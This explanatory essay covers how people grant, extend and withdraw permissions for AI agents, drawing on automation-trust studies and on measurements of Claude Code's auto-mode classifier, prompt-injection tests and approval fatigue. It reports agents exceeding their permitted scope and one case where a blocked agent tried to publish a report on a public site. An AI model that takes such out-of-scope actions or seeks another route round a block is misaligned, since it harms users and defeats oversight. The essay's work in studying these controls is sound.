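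These figures require the assessor to be 80% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, *whatever the old one's true failure rate was*. An update that only adds a safety check can meet this condition. If new software blocks mail to unknown recipients and changes nothing else, the agent can fail only in cases where it would have failed before. The remaining doubt is whether the developers made a mistake in adding the check.

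Replacing the language model is different. The user may be confident only that new models are usually better than old ones, which doesn't make a new model likely to match an old one that almost never failed in her mailbox. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues show that with this weaker kind of confidence, a longer clean record for the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. In the worst case, the harmful changes happen when the old version was excellent, and a long clean record is evidence that it was. In their example, confidence in the new version starts to fall after about 500 million clean runs of the old one. No email user will collect that many, but the result is a good reason to treat the table's run counts as minimums when the model has changed.

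Reusing the old version's reliability estimates is unsafe even when the new version is certain to be better. *On reliability assessment when a software based system is replaced* (2019) warns that using the old software's reliability distribution as the prior for the new software gives optimistic predictions. Suppose the old agent was equally likely to be fault-free or to fail on half its runs, and the new one is better, equally likely to be fault-free or to fail on 5% of its runs. If the user applies the old prior to the new agent, then after 20 clean runs she will be almost certain that it is fault-free and that the next 20 runs will be clean too. The correct probability that the next 20 will be clean is 83%, because an agent that fails on 5% of its runs often gets through 20 without failing.

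An update can also weaken the checks around a system. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate a safety monitor's effectiveness without reference to the vehicle it monitors. A user who reviews an agent's drafts is also a monitor. If the old model tended to get dates wrong, she has learned to check dates, and she may not notice when the new model copies in the wrong people.

### Access for the next 20 actions

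The email user can apply this approach by giving her agent permission that expires. After 20 clean drafts, she lets it send the next 20 routine replies unattended, and then the software returns it to draft-only mode unless she renews the permission. With even odds beforehand, the worst-case chance that all 20 replies are fine is about 83%. If a mistake would do too much harm to accept those odds, she can allow only four replies, which raises the chance to 95%. A limit on actions works better than a limit in days, because the agent could send a month's worth of replies in a busy week. Before renewing, she has to read what the agent sent, since unread messages add nothing to the record. If all 20 were good, the record has doubled, and she can allow twice as many replies next time at the same level of confidence. A bad message ends the arrangement, and a new model suspends it until she has worked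 out how much of the old record still counts. The risks of successive grants add up, as they do for a fleet. If she allows 20, then 40, then 80 replies, each grant carries a risk of about 17%, but the worst-case chance of at least one failure among the 140 is 38%. She should therefore use this method only for mail where she could tolerate one bad message.

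## How drivers, plant operators and agent users gain and lose trust

A permission that expires after 20 replies protects the email user only if she reads those replies carefully before renewing it. After weeks without a problem, she will probably read them less carefully. Some of the best measurements of this change come from drivers, because researchers can film them while the car steers itself.

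### Drivers new to partial automation

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver still has to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation. The driver doesn't approve each steering move beforehand, so the car's safety depends heavily on the driver's attention.

Between 2016 and 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT's AgeLab lent Volvo S90s to volunteers around Boston for four weeks each. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 of these drivers, most of whom had never used adaptive cruise control. After about 90 minutes of training, they drove the Volvo as they would their own car, switching on its Pilot Assist system when they liked. Analysts used 139 hours of highway video to measure how much of the time drivers were busy with a phone, the car's controls, food,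 grooming or something similar. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

| Share of time distracted | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
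| Group C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, as one would expect of people trying something new. In the next two weeks, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Group C was distracted almost a third of the time from the start. Its members did more highway driving, had newer software, and got training that stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups' training stressed its limits. We can't tell from the study which of these differences mattered.

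The figures for groups A and B also rest on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming. A couple of long meals could account for that. For group A, the 95% confidence interval for the change in distraction just includes no change. Some drivers tried the system cautiously and then gave it up, which probably made the later figures look worse, because they come from the people who kept using it. The study tracked time but not the car's mistakes, so the idea that uneventful driving made people complacent is the researchers' interpretation.

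In the 2024 analysis, the first ten drivers' odds of taking both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist rose about tenfold from the first two weeks to the last two, and the share of time with both hands off went from 0.5% to 6.2%. Group B almost never took both hands off. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that the first ten drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off after a month as at the beginning. That figure needs a correction, because in the 2024 analysis 17 is the ratio of the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds without it in the last two weeks.

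A second study followed 14 people through their first month with Tesla's Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot checked attention through a sensor in the steering wheel. If it detected no hands, it showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of the feature for the rest of the trip. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of reminders rose 26%, but that of escalations beyond a reminder fell 64%.

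The drivers had learned how soon they needed to nudge the wheel, and the longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off again afterwards. Someone who looked only at the escalations would wrongly conclude that the drivers had become more attentive. An approval button has the same weakness, since a quick click doesn't show that the user read the request.

Lapses in attention can be fatal. The MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics describes a deadly crash in Texas involving Ford's BlueCruise system, in which the driver was searching the car's display for navigation information.

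### Faults in a simulated dairy plant

The classic experiments on how faults affect trust used a simulated milk pasteurising plant. Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) describes four that he ran under the psychologist Neville Moray. The operators could run each of three controllers automatically or by hand. After every trial, they rated their trust in the system from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), according to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

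In the first experiment, some faults were brief and others continued. After a fault, trust fell gradually, over several trials. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See add that trust recovered gradually after a brief fault. When a fault continued, trust declined until the operators understood it and learned to work around it.

A simplified version of the pattern is

new trust = (1 − *w*) × old trust + *w* × latest result

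where a clean run counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and *w* is the weight of the latest run. Take 0.3 for *w*, purely as an illustration. If trust has climbed to 1, a failure lowers it to 0.7, and five clean runs bring it back to 0.95. Older runs matter only through the level of trust they left behind, so a failure after 2,000 clean runs does as much damage as one after 20.

If the failure rate is constant, one failure should raise the expected rate less after a long clean record than after a short one. With a uniform prior, a failure after 20 clean runs raises the expected rate from 4.5% to 8.7%, and it takes 21 more clean runs, not five, to bring it back to 4.5%. After 2,000 clean runs, a failure raises it only from 0.05% to 0.1%. People with short memories therefore forgive too soon after a short record and overreact after a long one.

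But relying mostly on recent experience makes sense if the failure rate changes, as it does when a pump breaks and is repaired. An email user should likewise give recent runs more weight after her agent gets a new model. If nothing has changed, a clean run from March counts as much as one from last week.

Whether the operators used the automatic controllers depended on both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in doing the job by hand. They tended to leave a controller on automatic when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to take over when their self-confidence was higher. In the second experiment, a model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's own bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers, and the third experiment confirmed the pattern with different faults. Those figures are high for human behaviour, but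 because the model includes each operator's bias, it would predict a new person's choices less well. In the fourth experiment, operators checked distrusted controllers more often than trusted ones.

Operators were fairly good at confining their distrust to the part that had failed. Lee and See report that a fault in one controller didn't lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. In another experiment, though, distrust spread within a single machine, and a pump's faulty display made people trust its controls less, although the controls worked well. Keeping a separate record for each class of agent action follows the same logic, but these classes are less independent than the plant's controllers. An agent that emails the wrong Anna may well invite the wrong Anna to a meeting too, because the same model picks the name both times.

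Trust also did not fully recover when an unreliable controller improved. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic controller would have done. *Most people dont trust automation and it gets worse*, a post on Dalhousie University's website, describes a more extreme case. The reliability of the automation's recommendations rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, but users' trust kept falling throughout. One explanation in the post is that people learned early that their own judgment was better and then paid little attention to the recommendations.

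After a failure, the email user should therefore return her agent to draft-only mode, if she can, rather than switch it off. She can then still see its work, so she will notice if it improves.

### Abandoning a better forecaster

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave this reaction its usual name in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). One task in their experiments was to predict business students' performance from their applications. Participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

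This was an error by the participants' own standard, because they wanted to earn more and the model would have helped them. They judged the model against perfection instead of against the alternative. Lee and See mention an even clearer case, in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

People also compare automation with themselves when making smaller judgments. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory test in which they picked out a picture they had seen before. In each round they answered, received a recommendation from an automated aid, answered again and rated their trust. Their ratings depended partly on whether the aid was right, but also on how it had done compared with their own first answer and on how the round ended. Similarly, Lee and See report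 that a navigation system's errors reduced trust more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one.

The email user should therefore ask how often she gets an email wrong herself. If she does so 2% of the time, an equally good agent would have a 33% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 emails, so a single mistake is little evidence that the agent is worse than she is. The chance of two or more mistakes is 6%, and the chance of three or more is below 1%. After three mistakes, she can be fairly sure that she writes better emails than the agent.

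In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants adjust the model's forecasts a little. These participants were considerably more willing to use the model, and the size of the adjustment they were allowed made little difference. Their forecasts were better than those of people who had to accept or reject the model as it was, mainly because more of them used it.

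Draft-only mode gives a user more control than that, since she can rewrite every sentence. It should therefore make her more willing to keep using a good agent after an early mistake. The finding is also a reason for caution, because a token amount of control might make people just as comfortable with a bad agent.

In cars, shared control may also help keep drivers attentive. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) compares drivers used to systems that switch off when they steer with drivers used to systems that let driver and car steer together. The second group was more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. Having users edit an email agent's drafts might keep their attention in a similar way, but nobody has shown this.

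### How people grant permissions to agents

Two studies are directly about AI agents. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 203 people in the United States imagined that they were training a personal assistant. They answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. The possible answers were "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never". Five of the questions also covered data that the assistant didn't need.

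In the ordinary questions, 17.2% of participants never chose "always", compared with 25.6% in the questions where the assistant made a mistake. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the mistakes made some users more cautious about automatic sharing. But the difference could come entirely from the number of questions, because there were only five with a mistake and 15 without. Someone who picks "always" one time in ten has a 21% chance of never picking it in 15 answers and a 59% chance of never picking it in five.

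The result for "never" is more convincing. The share of participants who chose it at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%, even though they had fewer chances to choose it. But refusing unnecessary data is the right answer, so the rise doesn't show that a mistake made people trust the assistant less in later questions. The study didn't compare their choices before and after a mistake.

People often didn't notice the mistake. They refused to share data 62.5% of the time when they recognised it was unnecessary, but shared it about 78% of the time when they thought it was needed. Users can lose trust only over mistakes they notice, so an agent that makes plausible mistakes may keep its access longer than one that makes obvious ones.

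Wu and colleagues also built a model that predicts a user's choices. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time for its high-confidence predictions. Such a model could spare people many approval requests, but it learns from their choices, and people sometimes approve things they shouldn't. Only 3.0% of the participants never shared more than the task required.

In their October 2026 study of software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues found that people also approve requests because they are tired or in a hurry, which is another reason not to treat approvals as preferences. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% paid less attention once an agent had worked reliably several times. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests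 were all similar.

Good experience also leads people to grant more access, but the survey doesn't show how often. In it, 57.0% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, based on "experience or reputation". That figure includes people who had never tried the tool and relied on the company's name. Limits on the agent mattered to more people than trust did, with 82.2% more willing to grant access in a controlled environment and 81.3% when the scope was clearly bounded.

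Many practitioners also said they would never give an agent certain kinds of access, however good its record. Sensitive data was off limits for 61.7%, full administrator access for 56.1%, and deletion for 23.4%. These limits resemble the 13 action classes that Taneja and Weber's system never promotes. But all these figures describe what people said they would do, and some of them may give in when an urgent job requires administrator access.

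### Promotion after an uneventful trial

When groups A and B relaxed in the second half of the month, they in effect promoted their cars. Even if nothing had gone wrong until then, they had far too little evidence to justify this, given that a single problem can kill someone. Group A used Pilot Assist for 1.6 hours in the highway driving analysed from the first two weeks. At the study's average speed of 62 miles an hour, that is about 100 miles, or ten miles per driver. By the rule of three, ten miles without a problem are consistent with a rate as high as one problem every 3.3 miles. If all ten drivers had pooled their experience, they could have ruled out only rates above about one every 33 miles.

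Moray defended people who watch reliable automation less closely. In experiments from 1993, operators with several tasks missed faults in a highly reliable system, and many researchers called this complacency. According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Moray reanalyzed the experiments and concluded that the operators were probably dividing their attention about as well as possible. Checking takes time away from other work, and even someone who checks at the ideal rate will miss some faults.

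His point applies to much of what an email agent does. If a mistake costs $5 and a review costs 17 cents, the user can reasonably switch from reading every message to checking a sample after a few dozen clean runs. But the ideal rate of checking depends on how reliable the system is and how much harm a failure would do. The drivers had not learned how reliable their system was from ten miles of driving, and a failure could do enormous harm. A user who lets her agent answer clients after 20 clean drafts has the same problem.

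A gradual loss of attention is worse than a deliberate promotion because it also makes the agent's record less reliable. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its drafts wrong. If the user catches every mistake, the agent has a 12% chance of appearing to complete 20 drafts without one. If she catches every mistake in the first ten drafts but only half of those in the next ten, the chance rises to 21%. She then trusts the agent more and reads even less. Lee and See describe the same cycle in plant operators, whose trust could keep growing despite occasional faults because they had stopped looking for them.

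They also report a flight simulation in which one group of participants had to take engine monitoring back from the automation for ten minutes. This substantially improved their detection of later automation failures. The email user could similarly write a reply herself occasionally before she looks at the agent's draft. She would also notice anything the agent had left out.

### Demotion after one fault

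Suppose the agent has sent 100 routine replies without a mistake, then misspells a colleague's name. The user is embarrassed and wants to go back to approving every message. With one failure in 101 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.6%. If she tolerates a failure rate of up to 10% for such mail, that bound is still well below her limit, and demoting the agent would be an overreaction.

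If the misspelling comes after only 20 clean replies, the upper bound is about 21%, well above her tolerance. The bound was already too high before the mistake, at 13.9%, so by her own standard she should not have promoted the agent yet. Demoting it is right, both because of the mistake and because the promotion was premature.

These calculations treat every failure in a class alike. A minor mistake deserves a stronger reaction if the same cause could do serious harm. The misspelled name doesn't suggest such a cause, but a lunch invitation sent to the wrong colleague might. If the agent picked the first matching name in her address book, it could send a contract to the wrong person in the same way. She should then stop it from sending contracts unattended until she has fixed the cause, even if it has a long clean record.

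If she isn't sure which kind of mistake she is looking at, an unnecessary demotion usually costs less than a wrong promotion. A trial that allows one failure at a 10% tolerance takes 46 runs, so going back to draft-only mode for 46 messages costs her less than $8 at 17 cents a review. A wrong promotion could cost $2,000 if it covers mail to clients.

But if she gives up on the agent altogether, as many participants did with the forecasting model, she loses all the time it would have saved her and gets no further evidence that might change her mind. Shane Mac had more reason to disconnect everything, because his agent's failure was serious and the agent had no clean record to offset it.

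## Claude Code, from asking before each action to automatic review

Sending an agent back to confirm-each mode protects a user only if she reads the requests. Much of the data on whether users read them comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, in which the agent asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this default with automatic review by a second AI model, arguing that many people were approving requests without reading them.

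### Six permission modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, which correspond roughly to rungs of the ladder.

| Mode | What the agent does without the user's approval | Closest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reads, explores and writes a plan, normally without editing anything | Draft-only |
| Manual | Reads project files and takes a few harmless actions | Confirm-each |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands | Confirm-each for everything else |
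| Don't ask | Uses tools the user approved in advance, and no others | Unattended, within a fixed list |
| Auto | Takes any action that the second model lets through | Unattended, with an automatic check |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything | Unattended |

A user can change modes mid-session with a keyboard shortcut, and Claude Code doesn't require a record of clean runs first. A user can also give the agent more access while approving a plan, by choosing "Yes, and use auto mode". Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, including bypass.

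### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed people who had signed up since September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) at around ten sessions to about 9% later on.

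Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something needs correcting. The rise in interruptions would then reflect active monitoring, perhaps by people who have learned when to intervene.

The figures could also mean that people review less. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, so she rarely has to interrupt it. If people interrupted 1% of turns when they approved each action and 21% when they didn't, the move from 20% to 40% automatic approval would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% even if nobody had become better at supervising. Anthropic mentions two other possible causes: experienced users may take on harder tasks, and the old default pushed beginners towards approving each action.

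The reasons for interrupting are also inconclusive. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to go on alone in 7%. Heavy users may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. A person had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 in the five months the study could cover.

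Both interpretations can be true of the same person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes as a hypothesis for later research that those who watch the agent and interrupt it review approval requests less closely. Watching works well for stopping a bad design decision, which takes the agent minutes to carry out, but badly for stopping a deletion, which may be over before the user has read the command.

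### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approved 93% of permission requests in March 2026 and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine, so the rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

Anthropic compares this with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. The difference suggests that people think harder about plans. But a safe plan can still not be what the user wanted, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step. People can also follow an agent's judgment while believing they are using their own. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 analysts worked with a coding agent that argued for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. On the analytical decisions,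 the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time.

Users' efforts to avoid the requests are stronger evidence of approval fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, and so in practice almost anything. These users had moved their agents straight from confirm-each mode to the top of the ladder.

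*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, examined 290 reports of problems and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request had not made clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

Heavy users can't realistically read everything their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read all their agents' output.

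### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To measure how well people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

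Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, or 13.6%. The classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that testers approved, and testers refused six that it allowed. Adding the human reviewers to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only to 89.6%.

Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more requests. This resembles the drivers' loss of attention with partial automation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the beginning. The classifier's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

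The study has serious limits. Anthropic designed it and had a product to promote. The testers worked on an artificial codebase, had nothing of their own to lose, and had a strong incentive to finish the job. A programmer would probably read a request to delete her company's database more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they're being evaluated, so the bias doesn't all run in one direction. The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

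Yan found much better human review in a different setting, where 34 people with no software background approved or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, and they blocked 59.6% of those. The requests were few and in plain language, which probably helped. Even so, participants blocked only 12% of attempts to phone the airport about a flight, which most people presumably found harmless, compared with 79% of attempts to post publicly that they were travelling.

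### Why 59 approvals become 440

These catch rates change what a record of approvals is worth. The usual threshold of 59 clean runs for a 5% tolerance assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. If she notices only a share *d* of them, an agent with failure rate *p* appears to fail at a rate of *d* × *p*, and the number of clean approvals she needs becomes

*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *d* × tolerance), rounded up

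With *d* at 13.6% and a tolerance of 5%, the apparent failure rate is 0.68%. Ruling that out takes 440 clean approvals.

| Share of failures the reviewer catches | Where the share comes from | Clean approvals needed to rule out a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The usual assumption | 59 |
| 90% | A very careful reader (assumed) | 66 |
| 60% | Yan's participants | 99 |
| 17% | Testers early in a session | 351 |
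| 13.6% | All testers | 440 |
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more requests | 1,197 |

A reviewer like the average tester who stops after 59 approvals has ruled out only failure rates above 36%. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 67% chance of passing all 59 of her reviews, though the threshold is supposed to keep that chance below 5%.

The email user's 20 clean drafts would be even weaker evidence if she had caught only 13.6% of mistakes. An agent that got every draft wrong would then have had a 5.4% chance of a clean record, so by the 95% convention the drafts would not rule out any failure rate. She almost certainly catches more than that in her own mail. If she caught 60% of mistakes, like Yan's participants, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 23%, compared with 13.9% if she caught every mistake.

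Collecting 440 approvals in one sitting wouldn't work either, because attention falls as the requests continue. Someone who catches 17% of failures in the first 50 requests and 5% after that needs about 1,080 approvals. All these figures also assume that the runs are independent, and correlated runs provide less information.

They also assume that a failure she misses stays hidden. If she approves a bad command and finds a broken file the next day, she can correct the record. The calculation matters most for failures that leave no obvious trace, such as sending a private figure to the wrong person.

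A user shouldn't respond by clicking "approve" 440 times, because she would learn far more from 66 careful reviews. If a review costs 17 cents and a mistake costs $5, careless reviewing that catches 13.6% of mistakes saves money only if the agent gets more than about 25% of its actions wrong. A few planted errors, like the one Anthropic gave each tester, would give her a rough idea of how many mistakes she misses.

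### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with two automatic checks. One looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. The other is the classifier, which judges actions before the agent carries them out.

The classifier reviews only some actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that the agent can read files, search text and edit files inside the project folder without this review. A programmer can usually undo those edits through version control. The user's narrow rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project folder normally go to the classifier.

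The automatic review works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reviews whatever the first has flagged, reasoning before it decides. Adding it reduced false blocks to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%.

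The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't argue it into approving an action, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it directly. The disadvantage is that the classifier may lack facts it needs, such as whether the "job abc123" that the agent is trying to cancel belongs to the user.

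When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which looks for a safer way or asks the user. This keeps long tasks going, but the agent can also choose a worse alternative. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Salerno and colleagues describe practitioners with the same worry, who asked what "deny" means if the agent can reach the same end by another route.

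Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If it's running without anyone to ask, Anthropic says, the process ends. This automatic demotion rule is sensible for an agent that keeps trying actions that get blocked. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to produce twenty blocks, so a session that reaches twenty has probably gone wrong in some way.

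The person who takes over is the weak point. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model handled routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the participants. It referred all seven actions that went too far, and participants approved them 46% of the time. Returning an agent to manual approval adds little protection if the user keeps clicking "approve", particularly after hours away from the task.

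### How much the classifier catches

Its 89% in the tester experiment is one of several measurements, and they differ a great deal.

| Actions tested | Share the classifier stopped |
|---|---|
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 89% |
| 52 real cases of the agent going too far at Anthropic (March version) | 83% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 93% |
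| 24 actions outside the permitted scope, after vague requests | 33% to 58% |
| The same 24 actions, with the permitted scope stated | 92% |

The last two rows come from the only independent test in the table, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They gave Claude Code and two other coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. For each task, a reference answer defined which objects the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions outside that scope and blocked 19 of the 52 within it. In this sample, there was no statistically significant evidence that it could tell the two groups apart. The checkers in OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code approved 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively.

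The classifier wasn't consistent either. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions twice more, with the same requests, it missed 10 and then 16.

The classifier often had no access to the rule being broken, so this result is less damning than it looks. A user might ask the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only her own. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. A human colleague might have made the same mistake, though a cautious one would have checked with the user first.

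When the researchers stated the rule in a sentence specifying which environment, owner and component the request covered, the classifier's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. They then ran the tasks again with these sentences included, and none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Each agent had 128 runs, so the upper bound on its rate of proposing such actions is 2.3% for tasks like these. The sentences came from the reference answers, so they covered exactly the right cases. Few users will write rules that good, but naming the object is a large part of writing a good rule. Claude Code went out of scope in about a third of requests with vague ticket ranges and in none that named their targets.

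Auto mode did best in tests against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test current Claude models, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. If all 720 were independent, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate. But the attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If the repeats add no information, only 72 attempts count and the bound is 4%. The right bound is somewhere between the two.

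For the email user in the earlier example, who receives about 18 hostile emails a year, a success rate of 0.4% means a 7% chance that at least one works during the year, while a rate of 4% means a chance of about 52%. Both figures are upper bounds. The classifier may also account for little of the result, since only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the same models with permission checks bypassed.

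### The vendor's evidence in place of the user's

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Business customers on other plans at first had to turn it on themselves. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although scripted runs still began in Manual.

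The change then spread beyond programming. In September, Anthropic merged its chat app with Cowork, its agent for office work. *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (Vonk, 2026) lists Manual as the default in the merged app. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Another company had made a similar move. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a classifier that is now the default for new users of the code editor Cursor. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions it catches.

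With these defaults, an agent starts near the top of the ladder with a new user, before she has watched it do anything. She relies on the vendor's tests instead of her own trial runs.

Pooled evidence is useful because a single user may notice very few dangerous actions. Suppose an agent tries something dangerous once in every 1,000 commands, and a programmer approves 100 commands a day. She will see a dangerous command every ten days on average, and if she catches 13.6% of them, she will notice one about every two and a half months. A company with many thousands of users can collect more cases in a day than she would see in years.

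As the vendor, Anthropic can also run the same set of dangerous commands against each version before releasing it. A user would hardly ever get 59 clean approvals before the system changed. Between the handbook's checks on 26 August and 12 November, the last part of Claude Code's version number rose from 246 to 322, or about one a day, though few of those updates will have mattered much to safety.

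Anthropic's measurements, though, are averages over other people's work. The classifier's results depend heavily on how clearly a particular user writes her requests, which Anthropic can't know in advance. They also depend on her computing environment. By default, auto mode trusts the folder she is working in and the code repositories connected to it, and treats everything else as external until she says otherwise. Spending an hour specifying which servers and services belong to her may improve safety more than spending a week approving commands.

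The gap is wider for the email user. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data are for Claude Code. A shell command that deletes a database is dangerous for almost anyone, but whether a sentence in an email is a harmless courtesy or a promise she can't keep depends on what she has told the client before. The published figures give her some reason to expect the classifier to stop a mass deletion of mail, but very little reason to expect it to notice a wrong date.

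### For and against the new default

The argument for auto mode rests on how users were handling permissions without it. If a quarter of sessions had no checks and reviewers in the rest performed like the testers, users were stopping about 10% of dangerous commands. The classifier's 89% is far higher, and even the 33% from its worst round in the independent test would be an improvement. Users who had bypassed permissions had no check at all, so any check would be an improvement for them.

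Data from real sessions support the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment, although it comes from real users with something at stake. It covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the risk of an ordinary one. People may also have chosen manual approval for their most dangerous work, and a model did the grading.

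Careful reviewers are the clearest exception. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who checks every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". If a programmer who catches 95% of dangerous commands switches to a classifier that catches 89%, the share that gets through rises from 5% to 11%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Almost everybody thinks they are careful, but few have measured how much they catch.

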